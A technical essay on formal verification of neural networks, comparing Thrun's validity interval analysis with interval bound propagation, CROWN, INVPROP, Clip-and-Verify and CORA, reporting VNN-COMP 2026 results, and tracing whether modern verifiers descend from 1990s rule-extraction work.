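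In De Palma's comparison, certified training lowered a network's accuracy but made its robustness much easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was 88.2% accurate on unchanged images, and 73.3% of its answers survived a strong set of attacks at 2/255. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of a sample of 500, though the network may be robust on many more. A second network, trained both with IBP and to imitate the first, was 81.6% accurate, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same sample.

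### What interval arithmetic can't prove

Some of IBP's limits remain whatever the training method. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved the three-point theorem using a network with one input. A positive output means "yes" and a negative output means "no". The points −2, 0 and 2 have the classes "no", "yes" and "no", and the network should provably give the right class on every box around them with a radius below 1.

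The output then has to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside that range, so it must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some box strictly between them has an IBP interval that contains that output. Some box between −1 and 1 therefore has an interval containing 0, and IBP can't prove "yes" for that box.

This doesn't contradict an earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that networks with accurate interval bounds can approximate any continuous function. An approximation may contain a small error, which the three-point task doesn't allow at the class boundary.

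VIA can complete the three-point task. Take the network

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad out = 1 - h_1 - h_2$$

whose output is 1 minus the absolute value of $x$, so it classifies all three points correctly. On the box from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, IBP allows both hidden activations to equal $\varepsilon$ at once and gives a lower bound of $1 - 2\varepsilon$. It can prove "yes" only for radii below 0.5.

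VIA assumes an output of 0 or less, so $h_1 + h_2$ must be at least 1. Neither activation can exceed $\varepsilon$, so each must be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. This bound is positive for any radius below 1, so the inverse step for the ReLU requires both $x$ and $-x$ to be at least $1 - \varepsilon$, which is impossible. VIA therefore proves the rule in one sweep for every such radius. The forward bounds are enough around −2 and 2, so VIA completes a task that IBP can't complete on any ReLU network.

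IBP is more limited for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at intervals of 2 with alternating classes and require a proof that the network correctly classifies the whole box of radius $\alpha$ around each point. IBP cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer when there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. With a radius of 0.5, it fails from nine points onward, even though the boxes are well apart and a network with one hidden layer can classify all of them correctly.

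More precise bounds remove some of these limits but not all. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied relaxations, which replace the exact set of values a network can take with a larger, simpler set. They proved that tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions of one variable than IBP can. But for some simple functions of several variables, even the most precise relaxations that treat each ReLU separately can't be exact, whatever network computes the function.

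## Which current verifiers also reason backward from the output?

Several current verifiers assume that a property fails and use that assumption to narrow the bounds on hidden units or inputs, as VIA does. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 international verification competition, includes two such procedures, INVPROP and Clip-and-Verify. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, has its own procedure. The main advantage of these procedures over VIA is that their constraints connect several layers at once.

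### A true rule that VIA misses

A ReLU version of the earlier three-unit network is enough to compare the methods. Its two inputs lie in [−1, 1], and it computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$

$$out = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 + 0.8$$

The user wants to prove that the output is always above 0. This is true, because $h_1 + h_2$ is never less than $2h_3$, so the output is at least 0.8.

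IBP places $h_1$ and $h_2$ in [0, 2] and $h_3$ in [0, 1], which gives the output a lower bound of −1.2. VIA tightens these intervals but still fails to rule out an output of at most 0. If the output is at most 0, $h_3$ must be at least 0.4 and neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ can exceed 1.2. These bounds narrow $x_1$ to [0.4, 1] and $x_2$ to [−0.8, 0.8]. However, the lower bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ are still 0 and the upper bound on $h_3$ is still 1, so the second sweep changes nothing.

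### Optimising each bound over the whole network

The modern method most similar to VIA is optimisation-based bound tightening. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) describes it as solving two problems for each unit, to find its minimum and maximum under the constraints of the network. VIA does the same, but each of its linear programs contains only one layer of weights, whereas bound tightening can put the inputs, all the hidden units and the output into a single program.

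That program then has to represent the ReLU itself, which is not linear. VIA avoids this by converting intervals at each transfer function. Suppose a unit has net input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, and activation $h$. A mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole-number values, describes the unit exactly with a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

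$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le ub, \qquad h \le z - l(1-b)$$

The unit is off and $h$ must be 0 when $b$ is 0, while the unit is on and $h$ must equal $z$ when $b$ is 1. On the example network, this program finds the true minimum of 0.8. On large networks it can take far too long, because the solver may have to try both values of $b$ for many units.

If $b$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program. Eliminating $b$ leaves the triangle relaxation:

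$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For a net input in [−1, 1], the last condition is $h \le (z+1)/2$. This restores part of the relation between net input and activation that IBP and VIA drop. The triangle is still loose in the middle, since it allows an activation of up to 0.5 when the net input is 0.

Thrun had noted a weakness in his linear programs, which treat each weight layer separately. The triangle addresses this. In the example, all three hidden units now depend on the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is at least $2x_1$ and at least 0, while $2h_3$ is at most $x_1 + 1$. The lowest output the linear program permits is therefore −0.2, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. This is much better than −1.2, but it doesn't prove the rule. The remaining error comes from approximating the third ReLU.

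### Linear bounds without a solver

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods for calculating bounds, also connect the layers but don't need a linear programming solver. They bound each unit above and below with linear expressions in terms of the previous layer. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) explains how DeepPoly substitutes these expressions layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The substitution runs backward through the network, but it isn't backward reasoning in VIA's sense because it doesn't use any assumptions about the output.

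For an undecided ReLU, any line $h \ge \alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. With the same slope $\alpha$ for $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the upper side of the triangle for $h_3$, the example gives

$$out \ge \alpha(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + 1) + 0.8 = (2\alpha - 1)x_1 - 0.2$$

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1.2, no better than IBP's. A slope of 0.5 cancels $x_1$ and gives −0.2, the same as the linear program's. Alpha-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which a graphics processor can do for many units in parallel.

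### Feeding the negated property back

None of these bounds proves the rule, because none uses the assumption that the rule fails. Adding that assumption, $out \le 0$, to the triangle linear program and then bounding $x_1$ narrows the range of $x_1$ from [−1, 1] to [−0.2, 0.2]. This also narrows the triangle for $h_3$, whose upper side becomes $0.5x_1 + 0.1$. The lowest output the linear program allows is now 0.6, which contradicts the assumption and proves the rule in the second round.

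*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) introduced DeepSRGR, which also reasons backward from the output. It starts with DeepPoly's bounds and looks for a region where the relaxed network could violate the property. The region is spurious if the real network never produces those values. A linear programming solver uses the constraints that define the region to tighten the bounds, and the property holds if no solution remains.

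INVPROP does the same job without a solver. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, designed it to enclose all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. It attaches a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$ to the output condition. For an upper bound on $x_1$, this gives

$$\max_{out(x) \le 0} x_1 \;\le\; \max_x \big(x_1 - \gamma \, out(x)\big)$$

The inequality holds because $-\gamma\,out(x)$ can't be negative when the output is at most 0. In the example, a slope of 1 gives $out \ge x_1 - 0.2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the right-hand side is at most $x_1 - (x_1 - 0.2) = 0.2$. A slope of 0 gives the matching lower bound of −0.2. Neither slope helped bound the output directly, which shows why INVPROP chooses separate slopes and multipliers for each bound.

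INVPROP can tighten the bounds on any layer in this way. It still relaxes each undecided ReLU to a triangle, and any permitted choice of slopes and multipliers gives a safe bound. Like VIA, INVPROP needs repeated passes because the bounds on a hidden unit depend on both earlier and later layers.

Kotha and colleagues tested repeated tightening on a control problem in which they wanted to enclose all the states from which a moving object would reach an obstacle ten steps later. It shrank the intervals in one hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and the volume of the enclosing region by about four orders of magnitude. The final region had 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The best earlier method, ReBreach-LP, produced a region about 4,000 times the true volume and took more than twice as long.

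The gains were much smaller for image classifiers. Kotha and colleagues tested four networks trained on MNIST, with 50 images each. The table gives the number of images whose classification each verifier proved robust, with the average time in seconds:

| Layers × units | DeepSRGR | Alpha-beta-CROWN | Alpha-beta-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
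| 6 × 100 | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| 6 × 200 | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

INVPROP raised the total from 149 proofs to 154. DeepSRGR's figures come from its own paper, which reported no time limit, while the other two stopped after five minutes per image. On the 6 × 200 network, DeepSRGR proved the most but averaged 1.7 hours.

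Kotha and colleagues also tested INVPROP on a version of the object detector YOLO with 167,000 units. Of the 116 properties that alpha-beta-CROWN couldn't prove immediately, it eventually proved 48, and six more with INVPROP. They applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers. Refining every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth, whereas ordinary forward verification takes time proportional to the depth.

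### How branch and bound makes a method complete

Better bounds make inconclusive answers less common but don't eliminate them, so most leading verifiers use branch and bound. If the bounds don't prove the property, the verifier looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, discarding the parts it proves.

A verifier can split an input's range, as ReluVal does, or split on whether a ReLU is on or off. In the example, one split on $h_3$ is enough. When $x_1$ is at least 0, $h_3$ equals $x_1$ and $h_1 + h_2$ is at least $2x_1$, so the output is at least 0.8. When $x_1$ is at most 0, $h_3$ is 0 and the output is also at least 0.8.

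Splitting on ReLUs makes a sound method complete because a network has a finite number of them. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so one linear program can check that part of the input region without relaxation. If the program has no solution, that part contains no counterexample, and any solution is a real counterexample.

With $n$ undecided ReLUs, there can be up to $2^n$ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 units. Good bounds make the search practical by settling many combinations at once. Alpha-beta-CROWN computes bounds for many parts in parallel. The "beta" refers to multipliers that bring the split conditions into the bounds, much as INVPROP's $\gamma$ brings in the output condition. For small networks, alpha-beta-CROWN can also call a mixed-integer solver.

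This guarantee doesn't extend to the sigmoid networks Thrun studied. Alpha-beta-CROWN can split a sigmoid unit's range at a chosen point, but the sigmoid is still curved on both sides, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear.

### Discarding the part that is already safe

Backward reasoning has a new use in branch and bound, where shrinking a part early can avoid many later splits. Clip-and-Verify exploits the fact that a linear bound may prove the property on part of a box even when it can't prove it on the whole box. In the example, $out \ge x_1 - 0.2$ proves the property wherever $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, so the verifier can discard that region.

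*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest and largest value of each input under the remaining constraints, as VIA's backward phase does for the units of the earlier layer. But each constraint here summarises the whole network, and a simple formula gives the answer when constraints are handled one at a time. Complete clipping uses the constraints to tighten the bounds on the hidden units directly. This helps because verifiers usually calculate these bounds once and reuse them for every part, as recalculating them would take too long.

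Both versions still relax the transfer functions but avoid the linear programming solver that VIA depends on. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, their procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round of branch and bound, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when they stopped it after ten iterations.

Clipping mainly reduces the verifier's work. On a controller-stability benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of parts from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time only from 115 to 84 seconds, and the verifier proved the same 40 properties. On a set of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of parts but increased the total time by 80%. For CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 out of 200. The clearest gain was on a difficult drone-control problem, which complete clipping solved in about 29 hours. Relaxed clipping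 and alpha-beta-CROWN without clipping both ran out of time on it after three days.

CORA carries the unsafe outputs back differently, using zonotopes to represent sets. Each point in a zonotope is the centre plus multiples of fixed directions, where each multiplier $\beta_i$ lies between −1 and 1. The calculated output set keeps the multipliers of the input set and adds new ones for the error from approximating each transfer function by a line. A condition on the output therefore becomes a condition on the inputs.

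Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, illustrate this with a network whose first output is $1 + 0.5\beta_1 - 0.5\beta_2$ and is unsafe at 1.5 or above. An unsafe output requires $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ to be at least 1. Since both variables lie between -1 and 1, $\beta_1$ can't be negative and $\beta_2$ can't be positive, so only a quarter of the original square can contain unsafe inputs. CORA then recalculates the output set for this smaller input set and repeats the step. Koller and colleagues report that this significantly reduces the number of subproblems in branch and bound.

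### Results from the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs every verifier on the same problems, each with a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and CORA came sixth.

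These are alpha-beta-CROWN's results on seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
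| Hard cases from certified training | not stated | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

When researchers first posed the verification problems for the aircraft networks, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winning verifier failed to solve more than a third of their problems. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ordinary ReLU networks, and a verifier has to relax each one.

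Another verifier, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. The proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark would rarely reveal an incorrect one, because its designers removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample.

The networks verified today are far larger than Thrun's robot-arm network, which had 14 units, but the problems are also different. Some of his rules covered a large part of the input space, whereas most image benchmarks cover a small box around a single picture. The controller benchmark is closer to Thrun's problem because it requires safety over the entire range of states, but its networks have only two to six inputs.

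The competition also exposed errors in the verifiers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What remains out of reach for language models

Language models are harder to verify partly because of their inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may have to test every possible sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Methods that use the weights don't have to list every input, but they need a compact description of the whole set. A box works well for describing small changes to an image, but it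 can't describe the set of all harmful requests.

One workaround is to draw a box around the numerical representations of several sentences with the same meaning. The competition's safeNLP benchmark does this for classifiers that recognise medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems. But each classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proofs don't cover the much larger language model that turns the sentences into numbers, or any rephrased sentence whose representation falls outside the box.

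*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for part of a language model, the attention operations in the first two layers of GPT-2. Attention combines information from different tokens. This version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. The bounds cover only small changes around five sample inputs.

CROWN gave tighter bounds than IBP on the smaller models in that work, but looser ones on GPT-2. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to verify properties of language models and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Branch and bound could in principle restore completeness for a ReLU network, but attention includes smooth operations that no finite number of splits makes linear.

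## Did modern verification descend from this method?

VIA is a precursor of current verifiers that reason backward from the output, in the sense that it is an earlier instance of the same idea. Dates and a comparison of the mathematics can show this, but they cannot show that VIA influenced the later methods, because two groups can reach the same idea independently. Showing influence requires a documented link, such as a citation, a shared author or borrowed code.

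### What existed before VIA

Craven describes a rule test by Gallant (1993) that used forward intervals before Thrun did. The test fixes the inputs that appear in a rule, lets every other input take any value in its range, and calculates an interval for each unit, layer by layer. For example, it accepts Craven's earlier rule about the network with five true-or-false inputs, because the output unit's net input lies in [1, 5] and is therefore always above zero.

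Gallant's test was sound, unlike the earlier test of Saito and Nakano (1988), which checked a rule on only two input patterns. In the first, only the features that the rule required to be true were on, and the network had to output "yes". In the second, the features that had to be false were on as well, and the network had to output "no". Suppose the network outputs "yes" only when feature 1 is true and features 2, 3 and 4 are all false. Craven points out that a search limited to two "false" conditions might accept the rule "feature 1 is true and features 2 and 3 are false". Feature 4 is off in both patterns, so the test misses its effect. Gallant's intervals let feature 4 vary, so his test would reject the rule.

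Gallant's test was published in 1993, before Thrun's 1994 paper. But Thrun's technical report also dates from 1993, so the dates don't show that either researcher borrowed from the other.

The arithmetic is much older. De Weerdt and colleagues credit interval analysis to Moore, who developed it in the 1960s. Moore proved that if you replace every variable in a rational expression with an interval and do the arithmetic on the intervals, the result contains every value the expression can take over those intervals. A unit's net input is such an expression, and an increasing transfer function maps the ends of one interval to the ends of another, so the soundness of Gallant's test and of IBP follows almost immediately. Lost dependence was a familiar problem in interval analysis too. The expression $x - x$ is always 0, but for $x$ in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

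The backward half of VIA resembles interval constraint propagation, a technique that shrinks a box by applying each constraint in both directions. Forets and Schilling (2023) make this connection in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, where they write that Thrun applied the forward-backward idea to neural networks. They call finding all the inputs that a function maps to a given set "set inversion", a problem that researchers have studied for robotics, control and parameter estimation.

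As mathematics, this is right, although VIA's linear programs apply all of a layer's constraints at once instead of one at a time.

The historical link is unproven. Thrun's 18 references include nothing on interval arithmetic or constraint propagation, and he doesn't cite Gallant. For linear programming he cites *Numerical Recipes in C*, a general handbook of scientific computing. The paper is only eight pages long, so he may have known more of this work than he cites. But judging by the paper, he seems to have arrived at the method from linear programming rather than by adapting an existing interval technique.

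Other researchers were applying interval arithmetic to networks for different reasons. Anguita, Ridella and colleagues (1996), in *Limiting the effects of weight errors in feedforward networks using interval arithmetic*, were concerned with errors in the weights. For example, a unit with weights 4 and −2, a bias of −1, and incoming activations of 1 and 0.5 has a net input of 2. If each weight may be wrong by up to 0.1, the net input lies in [1.85, 2.15]. The arithmetic is the same as in VIA's forward pass, but the uncertainty is in the weights instead of the input.

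### Polyhedra instead of boxes

VIA clearly influenced later work on rule extraction, and the best-documented case is Maire's. Maire proved that VIA converges and supplied the code that McGarry and colleagues used to test it. *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) treated rule extraction as an inversion problem, in which the task is to find the inputs that produce a given set of outputs.

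A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Its sides can slant, whereas those of a box can't. Carrying a polyhedron backward through a layer of weights only takes substitution. If the conditions on the net inputs are $C\,net \le d$, and $net = Wx + \theta$, then the conditions on the earlier activations are

$$CWx \le d - C\theta$$

Forets and Schilling give the example of a unit that computes $-0.46x_1 + 0.32x_2 + 2$. The inputs for which the result lies between 2 and 3 form the band

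$$0 \le -0.46x_1 + 0.32x_2 \le 1$$

This band is slanted and infinitely long, so no box describes it exactly.

The transfer function takes more work. The method divides its range into pieces on which it is a straight line and treats each piece separately, so one polyhedron can become many. A ReLU has two pieces. Maire worked with approximations of the sigmoid, but the three-unit ReLU network from the previous section, with a true rule that VIA couldn't prove, shows what polyhedra gain over boxes. An exception to that rule would need an output of at most 0, which means

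$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 \le -0.8$$

Each of the three units is on or off, so there are eight cases:

- If $h_3$ is off, which covers four cases, $h_1 + h_2$ would have to be negative, and activations never are.
- If all three units are on, the left side is exactly 0.
- If only $h_2$ is off, the left side is $x_2 - x_1$, which would have to be at most −0.8. But $h_2$ is off only when $x_2 - x_1$ is at least 0.
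- If only $h_1$ is off, the same argument applies with the sign of $x_2$ reversed.
- If only $h_3$ is on, $x_1$ would have to be above 0 for $h_3$ and at most 0 for the other two.

All eight cases are empty, so the rule has no exceptions. Polyhedra work here because they express the conditions on all three hidden units in terms of the same $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Forets and Schilling note that for $k$ layers of $n$ units, each with a transfer function made of $b$ straight segments, it can reach the order of $b^{kn}$. For five hidden units, as in Thrun's robot-arm network, that means up to 32 pieces with ReLUs, or up to 100,000 if ten segments approximate each sigmoid. According to Maire's abstract, the fidelity of the rules can be as high as the user wants, but a closer approximation of the sigmoid needs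 more segments and so can produce more pieces. High fidelity is also weaker than proof, because a rule that is exact for the approximated network may fail for the real one near a class boundary. Breutel and Maire later added a further approximation, based on non-linear optimisation, to handle larger networks.

This line of work had some readers. Holena's *Piecewise-linear neural networks and their relationship to rule extraction from data* (2006) cites Maire, but it is also about rule extraction.

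### Interval methods after VIA

Palade, Neagu and Puscasu, in *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, shared Thrun's aim of extracting rules from backpropagation networks with no special structure. They propagated intervals through the network, combined this with a procedure for inverting the network, and tested the method on a benchmark control problem.

The interval method of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues shows how tangled the ancestry can be. The user picks a starting point and a target interval for each output, for instance [0.5, 1] for the correct class and [0, 0.5] for the others. Gradient descent then moves the lower and upper limit of every input to reduce the error

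$$E = \frac{1}{4}\sum_k \left[(t_k^U - o_k^U)^2 + (t_k^L - o_k^L)^2\right]$$

where $t_k^L$ and $t_k^U$ are the ends of the target interval for output $k$, and $o_k^L$ and $o_k^U$ are the ends of the interval that the network currently gives. The starting point usually grows into a box that reaches the edge of its class. Gradient descent only proposes the box. What makes the rule valid is that the forward intervals put the output inside the target, which is in effect Gallant's test.

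Besides the MONK's problems, they tried a balance-scale task and a medical dataset on liver disorders. The figures are averages over ten networks:

| Problem and starting points | Rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Balance scale, coarse grid | 331 | 65.6% |
| Balance scale, finer grid | 746 | 73.8% |
| Balance scale, extra points in uncovered areas | 2,963 | 85.5% |
| Liver disorders, coarse grid | 6,357 | 92.6% |
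| Liver disorders, finer grid | 19,290 | 85.1% |

On the balance-scale task, using nine times as many rules raised coverage by only 20 percentage points, a slowdown much like the one Thrun saw with the robot arm. On the liver data, coverage fell as the number of rules tripled, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cite Thrun's 1994 paper, but only in a list of existing rule-extraction methods. They take their interval arithmetic from a textbook by Alefeld and Herzberger and their inversion procedure from a 1989 paper by Linden and Kindermann. So even a paper that cites Thrun, uses intervals and extracts boxes doesn't necessarily derive its algorithm from VIA.

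De Weerdt and colleagues worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Their networks estimated how good each action was, so choosing an action meant finding the input with the highest output. They cut the input space into boxes and discarded any box whose upper bound lay below an output they had already found. To tighten the bounds, they enclosed each hidden unit between two polynomials. For networks with S-shaped transfer functions, they used straight lines, which combine into linear bounds on the whole network.

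The earlier network with two sigmoid units shows how much this helps. For any net input $z$ between −4 and 4,

$$\sigma(z) \ge 0.357 + 0.12z$$

If $z$ is the net input of $h_1$, the net input of $h_2$ is $-z$, so $h_2$ is at least $0.357 - 0.12z$. Adding this to the lower bound on $h_1$, $0.357 + 0.12z$, cancels $z$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \ge 0.714$. The output's net input is therefore at least 0.214, whereas forward intervals gave a lower bound of only −0.464. The new bound proves the rule without any backward step.

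CROWN, published in 2018, encloses units between straight lines in the same way but carries the bounds through many layers. De Weerdt and colleagues are a closer forerunner of that technique than Thrun. Their 38 references include Moore but neither Thrun nor Maire, so by 2009 researchers were already using intervals to bound neural networks without citing VIA.

Interval-based extraction is still in use. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes how to use intervals to extract formulas from trained networks, rounding every bound outward. Every branch of the formula must give either exactly zero or an interval entirely above zero, so that the program can determine whether the branch's condition holds.

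### Where the founders of modern verification started

Five works from 2017 and 2018 did much to establish the current field: Reluplex, AI2, DiffAI, the paper by Gowal and colleagues on IBP, and CROWN. The first four present themselves as extensions of methods from outside rule extraction.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to give formal guarantees for networks in safety-critical systems. Their verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of constraints has a solution. They extended linear arithmetic with a constraint for the ReLU, which let them analyse networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could. Of the founding works, *Reluplex* has the most in common with VIA, since both use the simplex algorithm and tighten bounds on individual units. But Katz and colleagues built on research into SMT solvers, which others had developed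 largely to check hardware and software.

AI2 and DiffAI come from program analysis. Both names refer to abstract interpretation, a way of proving facts about a program by replacing the exact set of values a variable can take with a simpler set that contains them all. Someone who treats a neural network as a program and uses boxes, the simplest choice of set, arrives at forward intervals without needing to know about Gallant's or Thrun's work.

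Gowal and colleagues say that IBP derives from interval arithmetic. They cite three works for this, two of which they also list as SMT-based verifiers. Their discussion of related work covers mixed-integer programming, relaxations and the geometric shapes of DiffAI, but not rule extraction. They also had a different motive: small changes to an image could fool a network, and new attacks kept breaking the proposed defences, so a proof was needed to rule out further attacks.

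These accounts show where the researchers thought their methods came from, but not everything they had read, or whether Thrun or Maire appears in any of the five bibliographies. A single citation would not prove much, as the example of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues shows.

Later work on backward analysis has similar roots. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, by Dathathri, Gao and Murray, uses interpolation, a technique from program verification, to approximate a network's preimages from inside and outside. *PREMAP* (2024), a more recent framework for approximating preimages, cites that paper, AI2 and an earlier work on interpolation. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Corsi and colleagues that repeatedly halves the input intervals until the network's output ranges no longer overlap,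 then reports the percentage of the input space that violates a property. Thrun's splitting search and coverage figures had a similar form, but the review traces this approach to interval analysis and reachability methods, which calculate the set of outputs a network can produce.

### Rediscovery or descent?

The most direct evidence comes from Forets and Schilling, verification researchers who cite Thrun, Maire, and Breutel and Maire. They describe Maire's line of work as not well known, and write that five recent works on backward reachability in systems controlled by neural networks "do not seem to be aware" of the older papers. This judgement covers only one part of the field.

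They suggest that the older work had little effect because it dealt with approximations of the sigmoid, whereas most networks now use ReLUs. This is a good explanation for Maire's algorithm, whose assumptions exclude ReLUs, but it is less convincing for VIA, because a three-row table is enough to adapt VIA's inverse step to a ReLU.

Differences in vocabulary probably mattered more. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, lists "preimage generation" and "inverse abstraction" as other names for backward analysis. A search for either term would not easily find a 1994 paper on extracting rules. In the rule-extraction literature, VIA was known as a way of finding rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as an "explore & test" method, meaning one that searches for candidate rules and checks them against the network.

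Some safety researchers also seem to have overlooked the method. Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* of a "complete absence of analytical certification methods", though by certification they may mean more than proving individual rules. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules.

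Later researchers could find VIA. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites both Thrun's technical report and his conference paper, alongside modern verifiers. But its bibliography has more than 890 entries, so the citations are evidence only that someone had come across the papers, not that anyone had built a verifier from them.

The argument for direct descent rests on shared features that are less distinctive than they look: the negated property, the bounds on every unit, the linear constraints and the repeated passes. Negating the property is proof by contradiction, which is standard in automated reasoning. Intervals are easy to propagate through a network's weighted sums and simple transfer functions. Linear programming is the obvious way to optimise over linear constraints. Without any reference to VIA, de Weerdt and colleagues derived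 bounds that anticipated CROWN's, which shows that researchers with different aims can easily arrive at similar methods.

Independent rediscovery is therefore much more likely than direct descent. Evidence that one of the founding groups had read Thrun or Maire before designing its method would change that conclusion, but a passing citation would not be enough.

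## Is extracting a rule the same problem as verifying a property?

A rule and a property have the same logical form. The rule "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q" is true when no input satisfies P while its output violates Q. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines verification as determining whether any input to a network meets a given condition while its output meets a given unsafe condition. To check a rule, the user makes P the input condition and "not Q" the unsafe condition, as Thrun did with VIA.

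A verifier receives P from the user, but an extractor has to find a P that is true, broad and short. If P didn't have to be broad, a single input would do; if it didn't have to be true, "every input" would do; and if it didn't have to be short, the answer would be the preimage of Q, the set of all inputs whose output satisfies Q.

The rule is true exactly when P lies inside this preimage. Verification tests whether a given set lies inside the preimage, while extraction searches for a simple set that fills as much of it as possible.

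Forets and Schilling illustrate both uses with a small network that they trained to approximate $x^2/20$ for inputs between −20 and 20. They computed exact preimages and found that no input gives an output of 0 or less, which proves that the network's output is always positive. They also computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far outside the training range. For $x^2/20$ these inputs are close to −45 and 45, but for the network they lie between −80.9 and −77.4 or between 68.5 and 71.5. A verifier could have confirmed these ranges only if someone had guessed them first.

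### How hard is it to check a rule?

Wurm studied four kinds of rule:

- A propositional rule combines intervals on single inputs and outputs. Thrun's boxes are of this kind.
- An oblique rule uses linear conditions, such as "$x_1 + x_2$ is below 1".
- An M-of-N rule requires at least, at most or exactly a certain number of listed conditions to hold.
- A monotonicity rule compares two inputs. For example, a loan score should never fall when income rises and debt falls.

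Wurm proved that checking any of these is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. So a false rule always has evidence against it that a program can confirm quickly, and checking rules is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

The evidence against a false rule is a list of which ReLUs are on and which linear conditions hold at some counterexample. With these fixed, a linear program can confirm that such an input exists. For a monotonicity rule, Wurm runs two copies of the network and compares their outputs.

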